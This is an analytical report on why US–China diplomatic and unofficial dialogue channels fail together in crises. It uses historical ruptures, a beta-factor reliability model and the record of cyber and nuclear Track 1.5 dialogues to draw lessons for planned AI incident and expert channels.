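In August 2022, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States: one between regional commanders, one on defence policy and one on safety at sea. It also suspended migration, legal and climate contacts, and cooperation against transnational crime and drugs. Washington wanted Chinese help with several of these civilian subjects, which probably made them attractive targets.

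Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart climate talks when they met in Indonesia in November 2022. A year later, in California, they agreed to resume military talks and cooperation against drugs.

Between those meetings, a Chinese balloon appeared over the United States. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February 2023. The Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, but China refused, and the ministers did not hold talks until April 2024. Diplomats kept talking, with Blinken meeting his Chinese counterpart in Munich two weeks after the shootdown and going to Beijing in June 2023.

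The refusal had a precedent in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. In the immediate aftermath, neither the Chinese foreign ministry nor the military answered or returned calls from Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador in Beijing. In 1997, as the US commander in the Pacific, Admiral Prueher had told a Chinese officer that he wished he had had the officer's telephone number during the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis. Kan (2010) recounts this in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for the US Congress, and concludes that personal ties are of no use in a crisis. That is too sweeping, since such ties may help once leaders permit a conversation, but they evidently cannot replace that permission.

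### What tends to survive

Unofficial contact often survived these ruptures but did not end them. In all four cases between the United States and China, presidents, envoys or ministers restarted official contact. The strongest evidence that scientists helped end a rupture is from 1980, when the Soviet academy reported that the American academy's foreign secretary saw arms-control talks as one way to restore the broken exchanges. The full programme still took another five years to return.

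Practical work with little publicity has also survived crises fairly well. After the Obama administration announced arms sales to Taiwan in January 2010, China postponed part of its military contact with the United States. Yet an American aircraft carrier visited Hong Kong in February, and a Pentagon official went to Beijing in April to discuss finding the remains of missing servicemen. An exchange of test procedures between junior specialists is more like the search for remains than like a ministerial summit. But it would be harder to protect, because AI testing, unlike the search for remains, has military uses.

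### Shared causes of failure

The table rates how strongly seven shared causes affect each level of contact. The ratings are judgements based on the five ruptures and on similar episodes.

| Cause | Track 1 | Track 1.5 | Track 2 | Lab-to-lab | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the top | Strong | Strong | Strong in China, weak in the US | Strong in China, moderate in the US | Strong in China, weak in the US |
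| Visas and travel | Weak | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Sanctions and export law | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Funding | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| A few people or one host | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Domestic politics | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Change of administration | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Weak |

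**An order from the top** cuts off contact fastest and most widely. In 1995, after Washington granted a visa to Taiwan's president, China took four retaliatory steps in about a week, including postponing talks on missile technology and nuclear cooperation (Los Angeles Times' *China Halts Talks With U.S. Over Taiwan Dispute*). China also suspended a cyber working group in 2014 and arms-control talks in 2024. The 2010 dispute over arms sales disrupted unofficial contacts as well as official ones. It delayed a meeting of the Sanya Initiative, which brought together retired American and Chinese senior officers, until that October.

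**Visas** let each government quietly block people without closing a programme. During the Cold War the United States denied visas to some Soviet scientists even when their American hosts argued that the American side would gain more than it gave away. The China scholar Perry Link, who had worked for the academies' committee on scholarly exchange with China, helped Fang Lizhi reach the US embassy in 1989. He has been unable to get a Chinese visa since the 1990s, according to China Books Review (2024). Video calls reduce this risk, but they are less suitable for confidential discussion than meeting in a closed room.

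**Sanctions and export law** tend to outlast the crisis that produced them. Congress wrote the Tiananmen sanctions into law in February 1990. The law let a president waive them, but arms sales to China never recovered. Sanctions can also obstruct contact between officials, as in June 2023, when China declined a meeting between the two defence ministers because its minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions. The danger is more direct for AI companies, because a lawyer who is unsure whether a test tool counts as controlled technology will probably advise against sharing it.

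**Funding cuts** can shrink a channel that nobody has decided to close. Exchanges between the American and Soviet academies reached 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s but fell to 50 in the early 1980s, because the US National Science Foundation had cut its budget for them. The American academy's council had chosen to exempt these individual visits from its protest. The National Research Council found that money for American–Soviet science rose and fell with political relations, so a dialogue may lose its sponsor when it is most needed.

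**Dependence on a few people or one host** makes the other causes worse. When the National Academy of Sciences closed its Beijing office in 1989, projects from grassland surveys to biotechnology stalled together. AI dialogues have the same weakness if the same few well-connected scientists attend all of them, because one visa refusal or scandal then affects every dialogue.

Leaders face pressure at home to cut contact and a political backlash if they restore it, as Bush found in 1989. Spying allegations are especially damaging to such contact. In the late 1990s, they ended an exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories, even though its purpose was to make nuclear weapons safer from theft and accident.

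**A change of administration** can close a channel without a dispute between the two states. In 2001 the new US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was already reviewing military contact with China when the surveillance plane collision happened. He then approved contacts only case by case, and the main defence talks did not resume until late 2002. A new administration can also restore contacts that its predecessor cut off, as the Clinton administration did in 1993. The AI talks that opened in Geneva in May 2024 had not resumed when the US presidency changed hands eight months later.

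### How independent are universities and companies?

Soviet records show unusually clearly how a one-party state managed an unofficial channel. In December 1980, five secretaries of the Communist Party's Central Committee voted to let the Soviet academy hold preliminary arms-control talks with the Americans. They required the academy to agree its delegates' names and instructions with the party's science department and the foreign ministry, then submit them for approval. Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces the top-secret order. The talks therefore survived the freeze because the party leadership wanted them, and it could have stopped them at any time.

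Chinese universities and companies today are more varied and more international than Soviet institutes were, and their staff write papers and release software without asking the leadership about each step. A standing channel with Americans is more exposed to political intervention than that work is. The planned Fulbright postponement in 1989 and the delayed Sanya meeting in 2010 are signs that Chinese leaders can withhold academic and unofficial contact as a penalty. It is safest to assume that no Chinese channel would survive a firm order to stop.

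But leaders do not always give such an order. The Jiangsu delegation of 1999 still travelled because China wanted American business. In July 2023, weeks after refusing to meet the US defence secretary, Li Shangfu received the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger in Beijing. An unofficial channel can therefore stay open during a freeze if leaders find it useful and can allow it without appearing to back down. A quiet technical exchange that helps Chinese developers test their own models is more likely to meet both conditions than a public conference with American officials on the platform.

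American channels are vulnerable too. The US academy itself decided to cut contact in 1980 and 1989. Its exchange with the Soviet academy had begun under an agreement between the two governments, as Physics Today notes, and relied on government money and visas. Companies face export law at home and can come under pressure from abroad. In February 2010 the Chinese embassy in Washington called an American defence executive on a personal line at a weekend and implied a warning about arms sales to Taiwan. The firm told the embassy to take its messages to the State Department.

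The American side has one advantage in that its institutions can make different choices from one another. In 1989 the National Academy of Sciences stopped its exchanges while the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations continued. This protects contact against a decision by any one American body, but not against a Chinese order that reaches the Chinese partners of all these bodies.

### What five cases can show

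These five cases show that one order can close talks on unrelated subjects, a scientific protest can outlast its purpose, and an official line can go unanswered. They cannot show how often such things happen to channels in general, since all five were chosen because contact broke down. A fair estimate would also need to include crises in which nobody cut contact, and those leave fewer records.

Kan's history gives a rougher but broader count for one kind of channel, US–China military contact. Between June 1989 and December 2010, one side or the other suspended or cut back this contact at least seven times, or about once every three years: in 1989, 1995–96, 1999, 2001, 2007, 2008 and 2010. AI talks might do better, since some of these cuts were partial and military contact is more sensitive than most. But they might do worse if they come to matter as much to the military balance as arms sales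 do.

The evidence on survival is weaker still. Much of it comes from organisations describing how they themselves kept going, and no one writes the history of a dialogue that quietly stopped meeting. Most importantly, none of the five cases involved a working exchange between AI companies or testing bodies. The ratings for lab-to-lab contact are the least certain in the table because they rest on analogy with scientists, traders and weapons laboratories.

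## Working out how much protection an extra channel gives

Past ruptures show that channels can fail together, but not how much protection a second or a fourth channel gives. The calculation below can help a designer think about this. Its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often crises cut each kind of channel. Readers can substitute their own guesses.

### The beta-factor model

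Suppose each channel has a 30% chance of failing in a crisis, meaning that no message gets through it. If the channels fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, with two channels and 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, with four.

These figures do not account for common-cause failure. Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, gave engineers a way to include it, now called the beta-factor model. The model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group through a shared cause. Beta (β) is the fraction with a shared cause. If β is 10% for a group of backup pumps, one in ten of a pump's failures comes from an event that also disables the others. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the model as perhaps the most commonly used across industries.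 The model assumes that all components have the same chance of failing and that a shared cause always disables all of them.

To apply the model to channels, let c be the probability that a shared cause cuts all of them in a crisis, and set it at 15%. That is half of each channel's 30%, so β is 50%. Each channel's total has to stay at 30%, so the chance that a channel fails separately when the shared cause is absent is

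r = (0.30 − c) / (1 − c) = 0.15 / 0.85, or about 17.6%.

All n channels fail if the shared cause strikes, or if it does not strike and each of them fails separately:

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × rⁿ

For two channels this comes to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176², or 17.6%, which equals r only by coincidence. For four channels it is 15.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of c.

| Chance of a shared cut (c) | Two channels all fail | Three all fail | Four all fail |
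|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 11.6% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| 15% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| 25% | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The chance of losing every channel never falls below c, however many channels there are. With c at 15%, adding a second channel lowers that chance from 30% to 17.6%, but adding a third and fourth lowers it by less than three more percentage points in total. Cutting c to 5% with only two channels lowers it to 11.6%. A designer with money for two more dialogues may therefore do better to spend it making the existing backup less dependent on the main channel.

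A β of 50% is very high for machinery. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give a usual range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment and treat 50% as a "stressed" case. They add that β is higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. Channels between two governments share a great deal, as the suspensions of August 2022 showed, so 50% is not an extreme guess for several lines that the same leaders control.

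### Counting misleading messages

Extra channels also give false, garbled or unauthorised messages more ways to arrive. If each channel independently carries such a message in 5% of crises, the chance of receiving at least one in a given crisis is about 10% with two channels (1 − 0.95²) and about 19% with four.

Whether an extra channel is worth its added risk depends on how much harm silence and a misleading message would each do. With c at 15%, a second channel makes silence about 12 percentage points less likely and a misleading message about 5 points more likely. It is worth adding unless a misleading message would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as silence. A third and fourth channel together reduce the chance of silence by less than 3 points and raise the chance of a misleading message by almost 9 points. They are worth adding only if silence would do at least 3.4 times as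 much harm as a misleading message.

Two channels with c at 5% do better on both counts than four channels with c at 15%. However, the calculation slightly understates the value of larger sets, because it leaves out the chance that a receiver will spot a false message by comparing it with what arrived on another channel.

### Filling in a table of channels and causes

Real channels differ in how exposed they are to the same events, which a single value of c does not reflect. Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is what the components have in common that exposes them all to that cause. Their examples include the same staff, the same procedures and the same location. In August 2022 the root cause was Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the coupling factor was that all the suspended talks needed the consent of the same Chinese leaders.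 People who design channels can rarely prevent the root cause, but they can look for ways to reduce coupling factors.

The official AI channels agreed in September 2026 share several coupling factors. The dialogue and the incident channel both came out of Xi Jinping's state visit, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Economic officials had already discussed early warnings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). A military line could serve as a backup for the AI incident line, but a quarrel between the two presidents might close both.

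*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the beta-factor model that places one component in several groups, each with its own β. This version can show that two channels share one weakness while all four share another, which the ordinary model cannot. In the paper's example, three components follow the same procedures, and two of the three also sit in the same place. The table below groups four imaginary channels in the same way, with a cross wherever a cause would cut a channel.

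| Cause | Chance in a crisis | AI incident line | Military crisis line | Expert dialogue | Lab exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders order all contact to stop | 5% | × | × | × | × |
| Governments freeze official contact | 10% | × | × | | |
| Visa and travel refusals | 5% | | | × | × |
| Something particular to the channel | see right | 18% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| **Total chance of failing** | | **30%** | **30%** | **30%** | **30%** |

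To fill in such a table, a designer first lists the channels and the causes that could close more than one of them, such as those found in past ruptures. The designer then guesses how likely each cause is in a crisis and marks the channels it would reach. The last row of causes, each channel's own troubles, can then be calculated. The incident line escapes both of its shared causes with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. For its total chance of surviving to be 70%, it must escape its own troubles with probability 0.70 / 0.855, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that they close it. If this last figure comes out negative, the guesses contradict each other, because the shared causes alone would close the channel more often than its total allows. Shorthill and colleagues describe the same problem when a component's βs add up to more than one. One remedy is to scale all the βs down, but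 with channels it is wiser to work out which guess was wrong.

The crosses make a large difference, even though every channel has the same 30% total:

- The incident line and the military line both fail in 17.3% of crises.
- The expert dialogue and the lab exchange both fail in 14.3%.
- The incident line and the lab exchange both fail in 11.6%, because only an order to stop all contact reaches both.
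- All four fail in 6.2%.

On these figures, pairing the incident line with a lab exchange is more likely to keep some contact open than pairing it with a second official line. But a lab exchange can't deliver an official warning, so the next step is to count only useful contact.

### From open to useful

An open channel may still be of little help because of the expertise–authority gap. A channel is useful in a crisis only if it is open and reaches both someone who understands the message and someone who can act on it. If these three conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is the product of their individual chances.

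Suppose an official line, when open, reaches someone who understands in 50% of cases and someone who can act in 90%. Its chance of being useful is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 31.5%. If the figures for a lab exchange, when open, are 90% for understanding and 20% for acting, its chance is 12.6%. With c for this pair still at 5%, as in the table, at least one of the two is open in 88% of crises, but at least one is useful in only 40%.

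The 40% figure applies only if the people at the receiving end never speak to each other. If the Chinese laboratory can explain the message to the Chinese official, and either line can supply the understanding or authority that the other lacks, the figure rises to about 57%. This improvement requires a connection within China but no new channel between the two countries.

Putting an engineer on duty at the official line would do about as well. If that raised the chance of reaching someone who understands from 50% to 90%, the official line alone would be useful in 57% of crises. Practice might help too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis comes. Outsiders can only guess at these figures for the real incident channel, because its staffing is still unannounced.

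### How far the answer depends on guesses

With four channels, the chance of silence depends much more on the guess for c than on the guess for each channel's total chance of failing. If c is 15%, raising that total from 20% to 40% raises the chance of silence only from 15.0% to 15.6%. With the total back at 30%, raising c from 5% to 25% raises the chance of silence from 5.5% to 25.0%.

c is also the harder number to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reports that engineers have the same trouble, since analysts generally know a lot about how often a component fails in total and very little about how often several fail together. Decades of records from American nuclear plants have not solved this problem. The Electric Power Research Institute (2026), a research body for the power industry, warns that estimates for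 individual causes rest on sparse data and have wide margins of error. It also warns that analysts have to assign each event to a single cause. Someone classifying the postponed American visit to Beijing in 2023 would have to choose between the Chinese balloon and the political reaction to it in Washington.

When engineers lack data, they use checklists to estimate β. A 1987 checklist by R. A. Humphreys, which Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce, scores a system on eight points, including separation, procedures and training. Adding the scores and dividing by 50,000 gives a β of at most 30%. A designer of channels could score whether two dialogues share a funder, delegates or a ministry that approves their travel. These scores would still be judgements, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC 61508 safety standard's 37-question checklist look somewhat arbitrary.

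Another checklist method multiplies the scores. Shorthill and colleagues show that a system that does almost nothing to prevent shared failure on eighteen points (0.99 each) but does well on one (0.1) still gets a reassuring β of about 8%. A neutral host city can similarly make a dialogue look well protected against shared failure, even when both delegations need the same approvals as in every other dialogue.

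The result also depends on the assumption that a shared cause cuts every channel. Lagos and Ávila compared several models that were identical for any two components and found that they produced very different numbers of simultaneous failures in large systems. The difference already appears with four channels. Suppose that a political freeze comes in 51% of crises and cuts each channel with a probability of 59%, independently, and that channels never fail for any other reason. Each channel fails in 30% of crises and any two fail together in 17.6%, as before, but all four fail in only 6.1% instead of 15.1%.

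Evidence from machinery suggests that a shared cause does not usually disable every component. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 405 common-cause failures in US nuclear plants between 1997 and 2020, of which 69 were complete. The suspensions of 2022 also left some diplomatic channels open. The simple formula is therefore probably too pessimistic for a mixed set of channels, though it may be about right for several lines under one office. American nuclear analysts now mostly use models that estimate separately how often two, three or more components fail together, but these need far more data than anyone has on diplomatic channels.

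In Ma and colleagues' starting estimates, environmental causes such as fire, extreme temperatures or debris were two to three times as likely as the average cause to produce a shared failure. Faults inside a component were about half as likely as the average cause to do so. By analogy, a designer of contact channels should worry more about the political climate than about a retiring delegate or a broken video link.

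Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to run the calculation with low, middle and high guesses for c and see whether the preferred design stays the same. Two channels with c at 5% give more protection than four with c at 15%, but if c for the four is really 10%, they all fail in only 10.2% of crises, which is slightly better than the two. If the ranking changes that easily, the calculation does not settle the choice, and the designer should look at the costs and how useful each channel would be.

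### What the model leaves out

Governments close channels on purpose, and may pick the ones that the other side values most. A leader who wants to cut off all contact will close every channel within reach, so adding another channel within that leader's reach offers no protection. Adding a channel can also change the chance that an existing one is closed. Suppose a lab exchange makes leaders more willing to suspend the incident line, raising that line's chance of failing from 30% to 40%. Both channels then fail in 14.2% of crises instead of 11.6%. That is still much better than having one channel, but the two governments lose official contact more often than they would without the lab exchange.

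In the model, the need for a channel is also unrelated to the channel's failure, but an AI incident could cause both. If a Chinese power company finds an American AI agent in its network, Beijing might suspend talks in protest on the same day that Chinese engineers need to ask how to stop it. The 30% would then be too low for the crises that the incident line is meant to handle.

Failures that spread from one channel to another need a separate estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen cite a definition of common-cause failure that excludes these failures, so the usual estimates of β may miss them. A 2% chance that a spying scandal in the lab exchange would also bring down the incident line would raise the chance of losing both from 11.6% to 13.3%.

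Finally, the formula covers only one crisis and leaves out repair. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a version in which failed components return to service, so the result depends on how long repairs take as well as how often failures happen. Suppose a channel stays open for three years on average and then closes for one. It is closed 25% of the time. If people in a surviving channel help reopen it in six months, that share falls to 14%. This would be a large benefit, but the past ruptures offer little evidence that unofficial contacts shorten a freeze by nearly that much.

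## What US–China dialogues on cyber and nuclear weapons achieved

Unofficial talks might correct misunderstandings or prepare agreements, as well as shorten a freeze in official contact. The closest precedents for AI are the talks between Americans and Chinese on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. On both subjects, think tanks ran dialogues for years while the two governments started official talks and broke them off. The cyber dialogue preceded an agreement between the presidents in 2015. The main nuclear dialogue lasted fifteen years but did not lead to regular official meetings.

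### The cyber dialogue between two think tanks

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in Beijing began formal Track 1.5 meetings on cybersecurity in 2009. At the fourth round, in Beijing in May 2011, the American delegation included people from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, according to CSIS (2011). The Chinese delegation included people from the foreign ministry, the military and the ministries responsible for policing and information technology.

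The think tanks also ran two exercises in 2011, according to Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012). In the first, each side described what it would do if struck by a sophisticated computer virus like Stuxnet, which had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In the second, each side described how it would react if it knew the other had launched the attack. James Lewis of CSIS, who brokered the meetings, said the first exercise went well and the second "not so well". He coordinated the exercises with the State Department and the Pentagon, and officials who came as observers ended up taking part. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), "war games" was a misleading name for such sessions because the participants only talked through their likely responses and the help they would expect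 from each other.

After six formal rounds, the two institutes published a joint paper on where they agreed and disagreed. In an extract quoted in Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, they claimed that their agreements had "directly promoted" cooperation between the two countries. They were judging their own work, and the claim is hard to check because the meetings were off the record.

### The official working group and the 2015 agreement

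The two governments opened an official cyber dialogue, the Cyber Working Group, in 2013. According to China-US Focus, it followed four years of informal talks by CSIS and two other American organisations. It also followed a 2011 agreement between the presidents that cybersecurity mattered to the relationship, and about a decade of work at the United Nations and in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The informal talks may have helped bring about the official dialogue, but so may the presidents' agreement and the work in those two bodies.

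The working group lasted about a year. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and suspended the working group the same day, citing American "lack of sincerity" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014).

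Chinese specialists expected the damage to spread. *Suspension of cyber group will affect Sino-US talks* (Cao, 2014) quoted one who thought that most Chinese cybersecurity institutes would wait to see how the case turned out. The CSIS–CICIR dialogue nevertheless outlived the working group and held its tenth round in Beijing in January 2017. Lawfare reported that several Chinese ministries sent representatives. But the dialogue had slowed. The first four rounds took about two years, and the next six more than five and a half. The indictments may have contributed, though the dates alone cannot show it.

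Officials also kept discussing cybersecurity by moving it to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a broader set of regular talks between the two governments, according to the World Economic Forum's *Getting to Yes with China in cyberspace* (2017). This second official forum partly substituted for a backup channel.

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity. A new high-level dialogue was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

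The unofficial talks may have prepared this agreement. CSIS and CICIR had spent years discussing rules of behaviour in cyberspace and ways to build confidence, with officials from the relevant ministries present, and the agreement dealt with similar subjects. But there is more direct evidence that American pressure led to it. In December 2013, American officials gave their Chinese counterparts an unsigned paper that discussed sanctions and indictments if matters did not improve, according to CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*. The indictments followed five months later. In the weeks before Xi's visit, press leaks suggested that the White House was considering sanctions, and the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat "seemed to have worked". Even CSIS, which had reason to credit its own dialogue, described the strategy behind the agreement as a mix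 of pressure and accommodation.

Pressure therefore probably explains why China agreed when it did. The unofficial talks may have made the agreement easier to write, because each side already knew what the other meant and which proposals it would reject. Proving that would require a record connecting a session of the dialogue to a clause of the agreement. The pressure also reduced contact, since the indictments that may have helped to produce the 2015 agreement had led to the closure of the working group in 2014.

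The agreement seems to have had some effect. Lewis said in July 2018 that most people thought it was holding, though he feared that the trade war would destroy it (Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*). Outsiders find such claims hard to verify. EastWest Institute's *China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace* described it as somewhat encouraging that neither country had publicised a large-scale attack in the first half of 2016, but cautioned that attacks might still be happening.

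One modest official result, an email address for reporting incidents, is easier to measure. The US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security took almost nine months to set it up, and commentators mocked them for it. Chinese participants told the CSIS–CICIR meeting of January 2017 that the two sides had since used it for more than 2,000 incidents, mostly involving counterfeit websites, website vulnerabilities and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The think tanks could not have provided this service, because it needed staff on both sides with the authority to act on reports.

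At the same meeting, the Chinese participants were unconvinced by evidence American agencies had recently published that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee. The email address could not resolve such doubts. Some participants were interested in having a neutral body determine who was behind an attack. An American explanation of an AI accident would probably meet the same doubts, as the explanation of the Belgrade bombing did in 1999.

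### Fifteen years of nuclear dialogue

The largest unofficial nuclear dialogue began in 2004. It had met 22 times by 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, according to *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), a review by American and Chinese participants. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on it, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. CSIS ran the dialogue at first, and the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, later took over the main role. Of the two Chinese partners, one had ties to the military and the other to the foreign ministry.

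Over time, the dialogues drew more participants and more senior ones. The Beijing meeting had 29 participants in 2004 and later more than 80, including Chinese generals, ambassadors and weapons scientists. Officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles did not attend the first few rounds. From the late 2000s they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and later they sat at the table and presented papers. Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part, write in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) that these papers gave the Americans valuable insight into how the force operated.

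The two sides first had to agree on what basic terms meant, which took four or five years. The Chinese participants associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American said that Washington wanted to strengthen it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side had reason to use nuclear weapons first or start an arms race. The Chinese took the phrase to cover the whole relationship, and wondered whether it meant holding back China's rise.

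In 1988 the arms-control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which already met with Soviet scientists, began unofficial meetings with a group of Chinese scientists. In 2008 the two groups published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear terms. The channel survived the academy's protest in 1989 and was still running in 2020, although official nuclear talks had repeatedly failed to start.

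The participants in the Pacific Forum dialogue also became more candid. In 2008 the Americans learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed their policy of never using nuclear weapons first and decided to keep it. The leaders had also decided to rely on better weapons before considering building many more. Tabletop exercises, small groups and private conversations between sessions helped the Chinese participants speak freely.

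### Why official nuclear talks did not last

For the American government, a major purpose of the unofficial dialogue was to prepare official talks. The table lists the main attempts to start those talks.

| Year | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1997** | Presidents Clinton and Jiang agree on a high-level nuclear dialogue | China proves reluctant to hold it |
| **2006** | President Bush proposes talks between the commanders of the two nuclear forces | One seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008; the next falls victim to a dispute over arms sales to Taiwan |
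| **2010** | Washington offers an official briefing on its new nuclear policy | China declines |
| **2011** | The Obama administration proposes regular talks on strategic stability | Still no answer two years later |
| **2023** | Officials hold arms-control talks in November | China suspends them in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan |

Arms sales to Taiwan also caused tension in the unofficial dialogue, but the meetings usually went ahead without much delay. The dialogue continued for eleven years after the official seminar of 2008.

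The success of the unofficial talks then gave Beijing a reason to avoid official ones. When the Americans repeatedly asked for official talks, Chinese participants began to say they were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. They also feared that American officials would press them to reveal more about China's forces. The Americans replied that unofficial talks were no substitute and that they might stop paying for them. Washington had tried to make the same point in 2010 by reserving its detailed policy briefing for an official meeting. China declined the briefing, probably because it was confident it could get the information elsewhere.

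The dialogue ended after failures on both sides. The Chinese organisers postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on a military department and its head. No missile officers came to Hawaii in 2019. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general who wrote a chapter in Roberts, says that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that American border officers harassed several of them. When the Chinese side had not rescheduled the Beijing meeting by March 2020, the Pentagon agency formally ended the dialogue. The lack of official talks was one of its main reasons.

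Other unofficial meetings continued after China suspended the official arms-control talks in July 2024. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held a security dialogue in October 2025, after which the American participants met senior Chinese officials. In July 2026, NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, brought experts from both countries together near Beijing to discuss nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage (NTI, 2026). Official engagement on nuclear security had stopped by then.

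Yet four months after the suspension, the two presidents made the one prominent US–China statement on nuclear weapons in this period, the joint sentence on human control.

### Did decision-makers listen?

Chinese experts' advice reached the leadership but did not persuade it. After Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks. Roberts reports that the Communist Party rejected what seemed to be the unanimous advice of its experts. One Chinese participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

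American policy did not change much either. The Chinese participants asked at almost every session whether the United States accepted that China could always retaliate against a nuclear attack, but Washington never gave a formal answer. American experts privately agreed that it could, but said that no president could admit this to Congress or to allies such as Japan.

The dialogue may have had some influence through participants who moved into government. Roberts, who attended most of the meetings, was a senior Pentagon official for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013. The 2010 nuclear policy review emphasised strategic stability with China, a main subject of the dialogue. But Obama wanted more broadly to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, which could have led to the same emphasis without the dialogue.

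### The sceptics' case and the participants' reply

Sceptics can point out that Chinese participants often repeated official positions. Santoro and Gromoll describe the prepared talking points of the early years as "stilted" and the later exchanges on Taiwan as a ritual. According to Roberts, the Chinese arguments on arms control in the final years had not changed since the 1990s.

The talks also did not visibly restrain either side's forces. Chinese participants had called American fears of a sprint to nuclear parity unfounded. China now has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026). That would still be far fewer than the United States has, so the assurance about parity may yet prove true, but the growth is hard to reconcile with the "lean and effective" force that Chinese participants had described. The United States removed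 the word "limited" from its law on missile defence, although Chinese participants had objected to American missile defences for years.

The participants reply that the talks were mainly a way to learn. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation openly disagreed with one another, so they were not just reciting an official line. The Americans disclosed more, but most of it was already public, whereas China published so little that even small disclosures were valuable. Yao says the Americans eventually stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. At the 2020 review, Chinese participants argued that the American insistence on official talks had made these benefits harder to achieve.

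This reply answers the objection about official lines better than the one about forces. Most people who have assessed the dialogue took part in it or organised it, which gives them reason to think well of it, but they also admit its failures. Roberts considers it a success but lists disappointments, including that the two sides never agreed on what the risks were. Lewis Dunn, another American participant, wrote that nearly two decades of talks had done too little to stop the slide towards confrontation. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro (2022) thinks it is impossible to say whether the dialogues were steps towards official talks or mere "talk shops".

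The cyber and nuclear dialogues both mixed officials with experts and included the Chinese military and foreign ministry, but only the cyber dialogue was followed by a presidential agreement, in 2015. The format therefore cannot explain the difference by itself. Washington had a specific demand and a credible threat of sanctions on cyber theft, but little to offer or threaten on nuclear weapons, where Beijing saw official talks as a way for the stronger side to extract secrets. An unofficial dialogue does not seem to be enough to produce an agreement when one government sees no advantage in it. Two cases are too few to show whether the 2015 agreement would have happened without the unofficial dialogue.

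### Which lessons carry over to AI

The nuclear dialogue became more informative when the officers who operated the missiles joined it. In AI, engineers at the companies that build frontier models have the equivalent knowledge. A meeting of ministry officials and professors would be like the early nuclear rounds, which nobody from the missile force attended. Companies are harder to bring in than officers, because a government can order an officer to attend, but an American company has to see some benefit in attending.

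Because private companies control AI, unofficial talks about it also have a better chance of leading to change. Nuclear experts could change a country's forces only by persuading its government. If American and Chinese engineers agree that a test reveals dangerous behaviour, their companies can start using it without waiting for a treaty, so long as neither government forbids it. The failure of nuclear experts to persuade their leaders is therefore a less discouraging precedent for technical work on AI, though it is still a fair warning about anything that needs an official promise, such as rules for responding to an incident.

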